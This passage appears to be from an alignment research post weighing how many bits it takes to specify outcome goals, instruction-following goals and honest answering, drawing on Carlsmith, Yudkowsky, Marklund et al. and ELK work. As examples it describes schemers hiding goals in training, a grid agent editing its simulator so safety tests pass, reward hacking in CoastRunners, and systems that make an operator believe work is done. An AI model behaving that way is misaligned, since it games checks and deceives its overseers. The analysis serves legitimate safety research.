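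Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument is stronger if we ignore the size of concepts and count only the bits in their addresses. The intended goal might be at address 12,634 and "get reward" at 35,364, which take 14 and 16 bits. A schemer can have any goal that motivates scheming, so if one of those goals is among the first hundred addresses, that goal takes at most 7 bits. This gives the schemer's goal a real advantage, but only of a handful of bits.

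For a more general figure, he supposes that the system has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could become goals. Each can have a different 50-bit address, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits per address on average. If the simplest well-behaved goal has an address of roughly average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at a schemer's goal. In a trillion-parameter model, that is one in every twenty billion parameters.

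The assumed number of concepts is generous, at about a thousand for every parameter in the model. With 500,000 concepts, 19 bits would be enough. The assumption that the intended goal has an address of average length is less secure, because a scheme whose addresses are short on average can still give a particular concept a very long one. Carlsmith expects the details to get tricky and stresses how little anyone knows about what it takes to turn a concept into a motivation.

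### Pricing the warehouse goals

Carlsmith's sum includes only one pointer per goal, but "do what the operator asks, as the operator means it" combines several concepts. A rough way to extend the sum is to count one pointer for each concept in the goal.

The parcel goal needs to pick out three concepts: number, parcel and delivered. Making the number as large as possible isn't counted because the planner does that. The instruction-following goal needs six concepts: the operator, a request, the meaning of the request, the system's own actions, the relation of carrying something out, and the present, since a request cancelled yesterday no longer counts. At 50 bits per concept, the parcel goal takes 150 bits and the instruction-following goal takes 300.

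This count favours the parcel goal because it adds nothing for specifying whose parcels count or over what period. A goal limited to this week's parcels would need another pointer for the week.

Using 50 bits for every concept is also wasteful, because a system uses some concepts constantly and others rarely. The code for the horse race used short codewords for likely winners, and the same method works here. A concept that accounts for a share p of all uses gets an address of −log₂ p bits. Suppose half of all uses go to 512 common concepts and the other half to 32,768 rarer ones, with equal use within each group. Each common concept then accounts for one use in 1,024 and gets a 10-bit address, while each rarer one accounts for one in 65,536 and gets a 16-bit address.

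| Goal | Common concepts | Rarer concepts | Bits at the flat price | Bits by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | number | parcel, delivered | 150 | 42 |
| Instruction-following | request, meaning, carrying out, own actions, the present | operator | 300 | 66 |
| Corrigible | accept, assist, the system itself | operator, correction, modification, shutdown | 350 | 94 |
| Norm on delivery dates | tell, date, expect, miss | customer, delivery | 300 | 72 |
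| Persona | act as | conscientious, experienced, warehouse, manager | 250 | 74 |

The parcel goal is the shortest under both counts, but its lead over the instruction-following goal falls from 150 bits to 24. The persona goal was the shortest of the conduct goals under the flat count, but it is now longer than both the instruction-following goal and the norm.

The lead also depends on which concepts a system has. A model that spent much of its training answering requests may well have a single concept for doing what someone asks. The instruction-following goal would then need one pointer instead of six. The parcel goal could also shrink to one pointer, to the concept "deliveries". With one pointer each, the two goals could differ by at most 6 bits.

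How often a system uses a concept may not be the right basis for measuring how much a goal adds. A system might use a concept all the time to make predictions and still need a lot of changes before that concept guides its actions. Carlsmith considers whether concepts that matter during training are easier to turn into goals, and points out that this would help the intended goal as well as its rivals. In the warehouse, parcels and requests both matter every day, so this could help goals about either one.

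### What the sum leaves out

A goal needs logic to join its concepts together, as well as pointers to those concepts. "Operator", "request" and "carry out" could describe a system that carries out the operator's requests or one that gets the operator to carry out the system's requests. The more concepts a goal uses, the more of this logic it needs.

For a rough figure, suppose that each step joins two parts using one of 16 basic operations, which takes 4 bits to specify. The parcel goal has three concepts, which take two steps to join, so its operations take 8 bits. The instruction-following goal has six concepts and needs five steps, so its operations take 20 bits. Three concepts in a fixed order can be bracketed in 2 ways and six in 42 ways, so specifying the bracketing adds 1 bit to the parcel goal and 6 bits to the instruction-following goal. The logic therefore takes 9 bits for the parcel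 goal and 26 for the instruction-following goal. When the bits for each concept are based on its frequency, including the logic widens the gap between the goals from 24 bits to 41. The gap would widen further if the instruction-following goal needed extra clauses for conflicting or mistaken requests, and narrow if the parcel goal needed clauses for returns and lost parcels.

The sum also relies on Hubinger's assumption that every system has the same planner. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion gets in the way however hard he tries. If values and skills mix like this in a neural network, changing its goal means changing habits and patterns of attention throughout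 the network, as well as the pointer.

This could lengthen a schemer's description, on top of any parameters it needs for deciding when to hide its goal. A helpful system can earn much of its reward through local habits that never refer to a long-term plan, but a schemer must be able to drop its habits when its plan requires it. The pointer count leaves out this extra machinery. An outcome-directed system that pursues parcels openly, with no plan to change its behaviour later, may not need it.

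Finally, the number of bits a pointer takes doesn't depend on whether it leads to the right concept. "Delivered" could refer to "the customer has the parcel" or to "the database lists the parcel as delivered". "Meaning" could refer to what this operator has in mind or to what most people would mean by the same words, much as a question-answering system might aim at what people would say instead of what is true. If the world model contains all the candidates, choosing the right one takes few bits. For example, 3 bits are enough to pick one of eight.

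If nothing in the world model matches what the developers intended, the goal has to define the concept using other concepts, and the length of that definition makes K(g | w) much larger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts something like this for human preferences. The same could happen with "delivered", once the definition has to deal with empty boxes and wrong doorsteps.

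## Writing out an outcome goal in full

Using frequency-based bit counts, the parcel goal takes 51 bits, including the logic that joins its concepts. Those bits specify the phrase "as many parcels delivered as possible", but the phrase fits many different goals. If the system rented a shed in the next town and sent it empty boxes around the clock, some readings of the phrase would count every box as a delivered parcel, while others would treat the scheme as fraud.

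Someone has to answer at least six questions before the phrase ranks every possible future. The numbers of possible answers below are invented, and the bits are calculated from them.

| Open question | Some possible answers | Answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a parcel? | any sealed box; a box holding what the customer ordered | 4 | 2 |
| When is it delivered? | the customer has it; it is at the right address; the database lists it | 8 | 3 |
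| Whose deliveries count? | this warehouse's; the company's; anyone's | 4 | 2 |
| Over what period? | this shift; this year; all time | 8 | 3 |
| How do they add up? | every delivery; deliveries minus returns; the share of orders filled | 4 | 2 |
| What about risk? | the average result; the worst case; the chance of meeting a target | 4 | 2 |

Settling all six takes 14 bits, fewer than one rarer concept takes, and brings the parcel goal to 65 bits. The instruction-following goal takes 92 bits including its logic, and it also has gaps to fill.

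The goal takes so few bits to write out partly because the world model already contains the possible answers, and partly because the answers don't have to be good ones. The six choices give 16,384 definite goals, all of which take the same number of bits, but the company would be happy with very few of them. If returns don't count against the total, the system can send the same kettle back and forth all year. If only the average result matters, it will prefer a 1% chance of 200,000 deliveries, and otherwise none, to a certain 1,000, because the gamble averages 2,000. One could treat the attitude to risk as part of the planner, but then the same must be done for every goal in the comparison.

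### The diamond maximizer

Much of this vagueness comes from everyday words, so an outcome that physics defines exactly might be easier to specify. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond so that nobody would have to convey complicated human values to the machine.

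Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement, with time measured as relativity requires. Yudkowsky leaves the exact meaning of "bond" and the treatment of quantum states to the reader. Even so, writing out this supposedly crisp goal has already required deciding which isotopes count, how to add up the atoms and over what period.

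He still regarded the problem as open and extremely hard, and concluded that the complexity of human values is only part of why it's hard to give an AI system the right goal. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment, describes the remaining difficulty. An ontology is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains. Programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find diamonds inside the system's model.

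Programmers who understood chemistry but not nuclear physics could write a very short goal for a system meant to increase the amount of diamond. They would restrict the system to hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms, label carbon atoms with the number 6, and have the goal count 6s attached to exactly four other 6s. But the real world has no indivisible atoms, so none of the system's hypotheses would describe it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fit the data would be that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the system's webcam. The system would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe containing that computer. Ordinary diamonds would not count toward its goal, because they are made of protons and neutrons rather than indivisible atoms.

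According to Arbital, a practical system will probably run into the problem long before it discovers new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The warehouse system might at first model a parcel as anything with a barcode label. If the company switches to reusable crates without labels, and the system rebuilds its model around individual goods, a goal tied to the old entry for parcels would count only a few leftover labelled boxes.

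In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls such a moment an ontological crisis and tries to resolve one by translating the agent's goal. In his example, the agent's model of a corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. A model with five positions then replaces the old one. De Blanc's program searched for the translation under which each model could best predict what the other predicts. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end matched the old one, so the goal carried over. The new middle position had no counterpart, so the program translated it as roughly half the old second position and half the old third. If the goal had been to stand in the old third position, standing in the new middle would have scored about a half, a value that nobody chose. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too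 much computation for large models.

Commenters on the Arbital page object that the difficulty arises only from writing a goal by hand into a fixed model. They argue that whatever process taught the system what a programmer is can teach it again under new physics. This seems right for a system that learns its concepts from human writing. Its goal can refer to the concept "parcel", and it still refers to that concept when the model changes, so the goal doesn't get longer.

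The pointer doesn't guarantee that the new concept covers the cases the company would want. For example, carbon-14 bonds as ordinary carbon does but has two extra neutrons, so a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to either count it or exclude it. In the warehouse, the hard case might be a spare part that the customer prints at home from a file the company sends. Arbital compares such choices to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we know which parts of a human mind they share, where almost any moral consideration can bear on the answer.

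Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's only if its own variable meets two conditions. Once we know the variable's value, the observations are independent of each other, and each observation alone is enough to work out that value. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because every region has the same temperature and nothing else connects the fine details of distant regions.

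The meaning of "delivered" is fairly stable on an ordinary day, when the driver's photograph and the customer's reply both show whether the parcel arrived. If empty boxes are sent to a shed, the photograph and the reply disagree. The meaning is therefore least stable in the situations a system might create to raise its delivery count.

Conduct goals face this problem too. Arbital points out that a system meant to ask its programmers about doubtful cases has to identify the programmers in its new model. "Operator" and "request" must still refer to the right things when the system's ontology changes, just as "parcel" must.

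### Does a time limit cost extra?

A parcel goal without a time limit is more dangerous than one with a limit, so it matters whether "over all time" or "within this task" is the version that needs no extra bits to specify. Carlsmith discusses a system that developers train to collect gold coins in separate episodes, where an episode is the stretch of time over which an action's consequences can affect the reward. "Get gold coins over all time" and "get gold coins on the episode" produce the same behaviour in a system that doesn't know other episodes exist.

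On the usual argument, a goal has no time limit by default, because making a system indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work. A system that has five minutes for a maths problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. Carlsmith adds that an episode is a length of calendar time, while a system in training might keep track of simulated steps or words produced. A limit of 100 keystrokes could stretch over several days if the user is slow to reply. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely.

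However, training never directly rewards a system for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises such concern whenever it hurts performance during the episode. If the system spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, it scores badly. Developers can also offer it fewer coins now for more coins later, and penalise it for accepting. But that works reliably only while the system doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, a schemer may protect its goal by refusing the offer.

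Some people reverse the default for tasks whose solutions don't depend on the future. A chess engine finds strong moves without the extra work of modelling anything outside the game. On this view, a system that designs fusion rockets could also learn what makes a design good without having a goal about what happens to the real rocket. The reply is that we can define a good rocket, or a cure for cancer, only by what happens later. The system could test its design in an imagined world instead, but a goal about an imagined future seems about as long to write out as one about the real future.

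Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that goals limited to certain times or contexts are unstable in capable systems. For example, someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change. This may be true, but greater stability doesn't make an unlimited goal any shorter to write out.

Whether the limited or the unlimited goal takes more code probably depends on the planner. If the planner looks eight hours ahead, "as many parcels as possible" already means this shift, and extending the goal to next year takes extra code. If it looks ahead without limit, adding "this shift" takes one pointer and one operation to attach it, or 14 to 20 bits by the earlier estimates. A few thousand training examples would offset that small disadvantage if the limited goal fitted them even slightly better. No amount of data would offset it if the unlimited goal did not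 reduce performance in training, as in a successful schemer.

"Over all time" may also need its own clause. If the future has no end, ten parcels a day and a thousand a day both add up to infinity, so total deliveries can't be used to rank them. The goal then needs a further rule, such as comparing daily averages or giving later deliveries less weight.

Many conduct goals don't need a stated time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that cares whether its answer is honest but not about what the answer leads to. Its goal stops at the end of the episode without mentioning time. The norm about delivery dates doesn't need a time limit either, since it concerns only the message the system is about to send.

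### Some outcome goal or an acceptable one

A short outcome goal can be definite and still not be the one anybody wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with a simple goal, the game's score. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it didn't finish the course.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gave an early version of the claim that an acceptable outcome goal has to be long. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that makes the outcome its owner asks for more probable. The owner, who uses a wheelchair, asks it to get his mother out of a burning building. An explosion that throws her body clear would satisfy the request. He can add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but each addition still allows other terrible outcomes. *Value is complex and fragile*,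 a popular retelling from 2012, contrasts such a request with a cake recipe, which doesn't have to forbid squid or gamma radiation because human cooks already know not to use them.

Other versions put the point in terms of description length. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, and infers that an arbitrary artificial general intelligence is very unlikely to maximise them. Yudkowsky's 2016 *Complexity of value* adds the condition that the system must be complete when its builders finish it, with no chance to learn more by looking at humans. His version therefore does not rule out simple goals that refer to what people want without spelling it out.

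So "outcome goals are simple" and "human values are complex" can both be true. The simplicity argument needs only one short outcome goal, such as Carlsmith's "maximize hydrogen". The claim about human values concerns the much smaller set of outcome goals that we could safely let a powerful system pursue. It is a mistake to compare the shortest outcome goal with a conduct goal that a company would actually accept. The shortest outcome goal should be compared with the shortest conduct goal, which is something like "do nothing". If the conduct goal is an acceptable instruction-following goal, the fair comparison is with an outcome goal that would still be acceptable after the system had pursued it as hard as it could.

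The wishes and the recipe are only examples, though, and don't give a lower bound on length.

### A lower bound for acceptable outcome goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result for a simplified model. A designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* out exactly, so the agent receives an approximation, r̂. The agent knows exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and picks the policy with the highest expected score under r̂. It is therefore extremely capable, and its goal stays fixed.

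They describe a coding agent that looks after an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could rule out either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

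In the model, the contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a goal that contains no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that optimises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the whole world, so V̄ is close to zero and well below V₀. The threshold for catastrophe, V†, lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the uninformed goal.

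Not every outcome is within reach. The attainability of an outcome, p_att, is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might be. The theorem is that an agent can reach an expected true reward of V† or more only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / sup p_att) × KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward function and the approximation: the number of bits about the designer's wishes that the agent's goal contains. If the designer conveys those wishes in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that long. On the right, sup p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The KL term measures how different two coins are, in bits per toss:

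KL(Bern(p) || Bern(q)) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A special case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe and has an attainability of one in a million. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable. In the warehouse, each group might be one way the year could go, with its own combination of road closures, strikes and customer orders. The agent finds out which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it that r̂ ranks highest. But the designer had to fix r̂ beforehand, so the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in a large enough share of the million groups.

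If r̂ contains no information about the designer's wishes, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability V̄. Raising that probability to V† takes at least KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(V̄)) bits per group on average. Safety in one group gives no information about safety in another, so the bits add up across the groups. The first factor in the bound is therefore the number of situations the goal has to cover, and the KL factor is the information required for each one.

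Suppose that V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and sup p_att = 10⁻⁶. The KL term is

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits.

Multiplying by a million gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is roughly the size of a novel stored as plain text, and about 60,000 times the 65 bits of the parcel goal. A designer who conveys the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes supplies at most one bit per choice, and so needs at least 4 million choices.

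Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for their coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure seems to overstate the KL factor, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to point to a safe one, even if its full description would take terabytes.

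### How far the bound reaches

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Approval of one future is therefore no evidence about another, even if they differ only in what one customer had for lunch. Real preferences aren't independent in this way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, which divides outcomes into known cells. Rewards are the same within a cell and independent between cells, and the theorem uses the attainability of whole cells instead of single outcomes.

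They argue that this may not lower the bound much. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same circumstances, the cell is no more attainable than any one of them. But similar outcomes often belong to different circumstances. For example, "Every customer got what they ordered" covers one outcome for a rainy year and another for a dry one. Suppose a cell contains a thousand outcomes, each attainable in a different one-in-a-million circumstance. The cell's attainability is then one in a thousand, and if no other cell is more attainable, the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. A cell that some policy can reach in every circumstance would lower the bound to 4 bits.

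The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. But people probably came to want things they could often get, so safe outcomes should be easier to specify than the model implies.

Even a high bound doesn't determine where the bits have to come from. A pretraining corpus contains terabytes of human writing, much of it about what people like, fear and complain about. If the world model has absorbed that information, those bits count towards K(w), and K(g | w) may be little more than the length of a pointer. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. A world model could likewise already contain most of the information needed to pick out "a future that the company would approve of", at least among familiar futures.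 Human writing contains much less information about the strange futures that a very capable optimiser might choose between.

The bound also assumes that the designer fixes the goal before the agent learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues expect a designer to need less information in advance if the agent can receive feedback as it works, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its environment what the designer wants. They also prove that, under a mild condition, a goal with very few bits of information about the designer's wishes can still do better than V₀ if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to the harmless uninformed policies. They acknowledge that many current systems finish training and then run with fixed weights, without explicitly optimising an outcome goal.

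Marklund and colleagues prove no matching bound for objectives that score actions directly, which they call deontological. The most trivial conduct goal is to carry out one fixed policy whatever happens. In their model, the best such policy has an expected reward of V₀, so it is safe by their definition, and choosing it requires no bits of information about what the particular designer wants. An equally safe outcome goal for the same capable agent may need millions of bits. But a robot following the fixed policy falls over and delivers nothing. A conduct goal that gets parcels to customers has to contain some information about what the operator wants, and the theorem does not quantify how much.

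## Writing out "do what the operator asks" in full

A goal can refer to the operator instead of listing the operator's wishes. This is indirect specification, and it leaves the details in the operator's head until the system needs them. For example, the warehouse manager knows that the loading bay floods in heavy rain and that one customer hates her neighbours taking in her parcels. A goal about parcels would need clauses for such details to be acceptable to the company, but an instruction-following goal can leave them out because the manager can mention them when they matter.

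Seth Herd gives the example of world peace. A developer could build a system whose goal is world peace, under some definition, or one whose goal is to do as its developer says, and then tell it to work for world peace. If the developer later notices a flaw in the definition, the first system keeps the flawed definition. The second system has only a pointer to the developer's wishes, so what it tries to achieve changes when those wishes change, without anyone modifying its goal. The description length K(g | w) includes the pointer once, and the system learns of each later change of mind as ordinary information about the world.

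Paul Christiano proposed a related design, the act-based agent, which chooses each action according to what its user would want from that action and has no long-term goal of its own. It would load Thursday's lorries the way the manager would want, without aiming at any particular future for the company.

Designers can leave the finished system to work out what the operator wants, but this succeeds only if the goal points to those wishes precisely enough. That depends on what "operator", "asks" and "means" refer to in awkward cases.

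### Six gaps in the phrase

The instruction-following goal takes 92 bits by the frequency-based count, including its logic. Like the parcel goal, it leaves at least six questions open. The numbers of possible answers are again invented.

| Open question | Some possible answers | Answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the operator? | this individual; whoever holds the post; anyone the company authorises | 8 | 3 |
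| What counts as an instruction? | direct orders; any stated wish; orders through the proper channel | 8 | 3 |
| Letter or intent? | the words; what the operator has in mind; what most people would mean | 4 | 2 |
| Now or on reflection? | what the operator wants now; what they would want after thinking it over | 4 | 2 |
| What if orders conflict? | the newest wins; the oldest wins; the system asks | 8 | 3 |
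| How may the system influence the next order? | only by answering questions; by volunteering facts; by any means the operator would accept | 8 | 3 |

Settling all six questions takes 16 bits and brings the goal to 108 bits, compared with 65 for the full parcel goal. The parcel goal was already 41 bits shorter when both phrases were vague, so filling the gaps widens the difference by only 2 bits. But this calculation assumes that the world model already contains the possible answers, which is doubtful for some of the questions.

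Most of the first question is easy. When one manager replaces another, a model trained on human writing can identify who now gives the orders, and the goal only has to specify whoever holds the post rather than a particular person. Whether a caller is the manager or someone imitating their voice is a factual question, so it calls for better evidence, not a longer goal. Copies of the manager are harder to deal with. Suppose the manager goes on leave and sets up an AI stand-in, trained on years of their emails, to give the orders they would have given. Human writing offers little settled usage on whether the stand-in counts as the operator, so the goal probably needs an extra clause, though it could be as short as "ask the company".

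The world model is also good at recognising instructions. "Could someone look at aisle four?" is a request, while a sarcastic "go on, drop another pallet" isn't, and any competent reader of English can tell them apart. If the manager forwards a supplier's email containing the words "ignore previous instructions", the system can distinguish the supplier's words from the manager's. The goal still has to specify whether a wish the system merely overhears counts as an order.

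Specifying whether to follow the letter or the intent of an instruction also takes few bits, because people constantly write about both. Herd's version has the system infer the intent and check with the operator when it isn't clear. Writing this into the goal takes two more concepts and two more operations, or 28 to 40 bits by the earlier estimates. If the operator instead tells the system to check, the goal gets no longer.

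On a Friday night the manager may want everything out by morning, and then wish on Monday that the drivers had rested. What the manager wants on Friday is a fact that the system can try to find out. To define what the manager would want on reflection, someone has to decide how long the manager reflects, with what information and in whose company, and each choice can give a different result. A good world model might predict all of these results, but it can't settle which one counts. A goal that relies on reflection is therefore much longer than it looks. A goal about present requests avoids this extra length, and the 92 bits already include a pointer to the present.

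People have sensible defaults for conflicting orders, such as letting a later, more specific order override an earlier general one, but training might produce a different rule. If the system obeys later orders only where they don't conflict with earlier ones, nobody can correct it by giving a new order. A system that maximises the number of instructions it follows over time has an outcome goal. This is true of the system that critics of Herd's proposal imagine, which arranges for people to give it trillions of easy instructions.

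The sixth question is the hardest to answer from the world model. The system may be able to predict how each wording of a report would change the manager's next order, but those predictions don't settle which wordings are acceptable, and attempts to define manipulation formally have so far failed. Herd suggests telling the system not to manipulate its operator and having it state what it takes that to mean. This again moves length from the goal into an instruction, and it works only if the system already follows instructions well enough to give an honest account of itself.

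### Honest answers and predicted answers

Even if every word of the goal has an entry in the world model, training may attach the goal to a related entry that fits the data just as well. Christiano developed this worry in a series of posts from 2021. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a system that learns both to do some task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably. It might learn to answer honestly to the best of its ability, or it might learn to predict what a human would answer. The two policies give the same answers to every training question but different answers to questions that people would get wrong.

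Researchers call a system of the first kind a direct translator and one of the second kind a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them using the example of a camera pointed at a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond is still there in one possible world and gone in another, but the camera shows the same picture in both. When someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second, while the human simulator answers "yes" in both.

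In the warehouse, the camera over aisle four might freeze on an old image of a clear aisle while the robots' sensors detect a fallen pallet. If the manager asks whether the aisle is clear, an honest system answers no and a human simulator answers yes. Systems can also differ in this way when the manager gives an order. Told to "clear aisle four", one system moves the pallet and the other makes sure the manager thinks the aisle is clear.

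Christiano's *A problem and three ideas* gives illustrative figures for the difference. The world model takes a trillion bits, answering honestly takes another 10,000, and predicting human answers takes only another 1,000. Honest answering takes more bits because it needs an account of how language refers to things in the world model. A system that can predict people already has such an account inside its model of them, so the honest system in effect describes language twice. If each bit halves a policy's prior probability, the 9,000-bit gap makes honest answering 2^9000 times less likely than predicting human answers. By comparison, the parcel goal and the instruction-following goal differ by only 43 bits.

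The figures are made up, though, and the same post shows how the gap might close. Christiano imagines first building a model with both answering parts but only half of the world model, leaving out most of the knowledge about people. This takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. The second half then has to describe people whose answers agree with the honest part on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 of the possible descriptions of people would make them use language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. That brings the total to a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the human simulator. Christiano doubted that much of the specific proposal would survive. But the example suggests that honesty takes more bits here mainly because the model learns about people first and then has to learn language again.

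Mistakes in the training answers could matter more than a difference in length. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong in a way the system can detect, and each such error adds 10 bits to an honest system's prediction loss. That averages a hundredth of a bit per example, or 9,000 bits over 900,000 examples. The errors add nothing to the human simulator's loss, because it predicts them too.

Perfect feedback wouldn't remove the problem entirely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so its developers can't directly check its answers about sunshine. The paper proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that simulates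 the evaluation could earn the same reward as an honest one. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong, so a bias toward short descriptions could still favour either system.

### When the system's concepts differ from ours

So far, honest answering has needed only an account of language. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* adds the possibility that the system and its operator divide up the world differently. People might think in terms of whole objects, for example, while the system tracks small parts that can join and separate. Christiano writes the two ways of answering a question q, given observations ω such as a video, as

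HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here s is a possible course of events in the human's model, P gives the human's probabilities, and O(s) is what the human would observe if s happened. The system's versions are s′, P′ and O′. In the first line, the system works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the second, it works out in its own terms what happened, uses the map c to translate this into human terms, and then answers. Both need the two world models, but only honest answering needs c, which could be long.

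Christiano wasn't very confident in this argument. The system's world model together with c nearly determines the human's world model, so describing c might save most of the bits needed to describe human beliefs. He also considered making observation more elaborate by having AI helpers set up extra sensors. Predicting human answers would then require describing those sensors, so honest answering might become the shorter policy.

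Other attempts to favour honesty depend on how answers vary between situations. The Alignment Research Center mentions rewarding answers that vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answers for worlds that look alike. Christiano also tried requiring similar situations to have similar translations. A human simulator would break this requirement, because it would label a perfectly faked video as real and many slightly botched versions of it as fake. He found the idea appealing but couldn't make it work.

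Outcome goals can need translation too. If "delivered" means that the customer really has the parcel, the parcel goal needs c as much as the instruction-following goal does, and "looks delivered to anyone who checks" is a similar competing goal. Only goals stated in the system's own terms need no translation, and those include pointless conduct goals as well as outcome goals. Translation may also add little complexity for a system that learned most of its concepts from human writing.

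There is some evidence that trained models contain the information an honest policy would need to refer to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a network's activations that relate to truth without labelling its internal states. But a model that has this information may not report it. The AI company Anthropic asked models factual questions neutrally, then applied pressure, and collected cases in which they contradicted facts they had earlier stated correctly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that frontier systems seem to be improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. This would be expected if training sometimes aims at the evaluator's judgement, although ordinary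 carelessness could also produce much of it.

### From predicting answers to distant goals

If honest answering loses to predicting human answers, that doesn't directly support outcome goals, because both are conduct goals about how the system answers. Christiano often has in mind a system that pursues a good score for its own sake. Such a system may aim at a result, but an immediate one that doesn't require influence over the wider world.

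Scheming makes outcome goals relevant again. A schemer would also tell its evaluators what they want to hear, and the shortest goal that could motivate scheming might be shorter than any description of honesty or human judgement.

But a schemer that wants paperclips has to work out that good marks would help it get them, and then predict its evaluators. The human simulator only has to make the prediction. During training, a language model also sees an enormous number of direct examples of how people answer questions, and far less about what would serve an arbitrary long-term goal. In a weak system, the disadvantage of the extra reasoning could outweigh the advantage of a shorter goal, but that disadvantage shrinks as systems reason better. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* accordingly predicts that simple forms of telling people what they want to hear will appear much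 earlier than deception in the service of a long-term plan.

### How exact the goal has to be

Carlsmith argues that an instruction-following goal doesn't need to match the intended one exactly. He accepts that if a system optimises a slightly wrong long-term outcome goal hard enough, the result may be worthless to people. But a system that follows instructions safely mainly has to reject harmful options, and only in the situations it meets. He compares it to a program that sorts pictures of cats. The program may make some mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use.

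Given his point, we need only log₂(1/q) bits to pick out an acceptable reading, where q is the share of possible readings that are acceptable. The six questions about instructions have 65,536 combinations of answers. If one combination in eight were acceptable, the goal would need 3 bits of guidance instead of 16. For the parcel goal, perhaps none of the 16,384 combinations would be acceptable after a very capable system had pursued the goal for years. A safe version would then need much more than a choice among them.

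"Do what the operator asks" has many acceptable readings, which is a good reason to think an acceptable instruction-following goal is easier to specify than an acceptable outcome goal. This matters less for the simplicity argument, because training doesn't favour a goal for being acceptable, and having many acceptable readings doesn't make any of them shorter.

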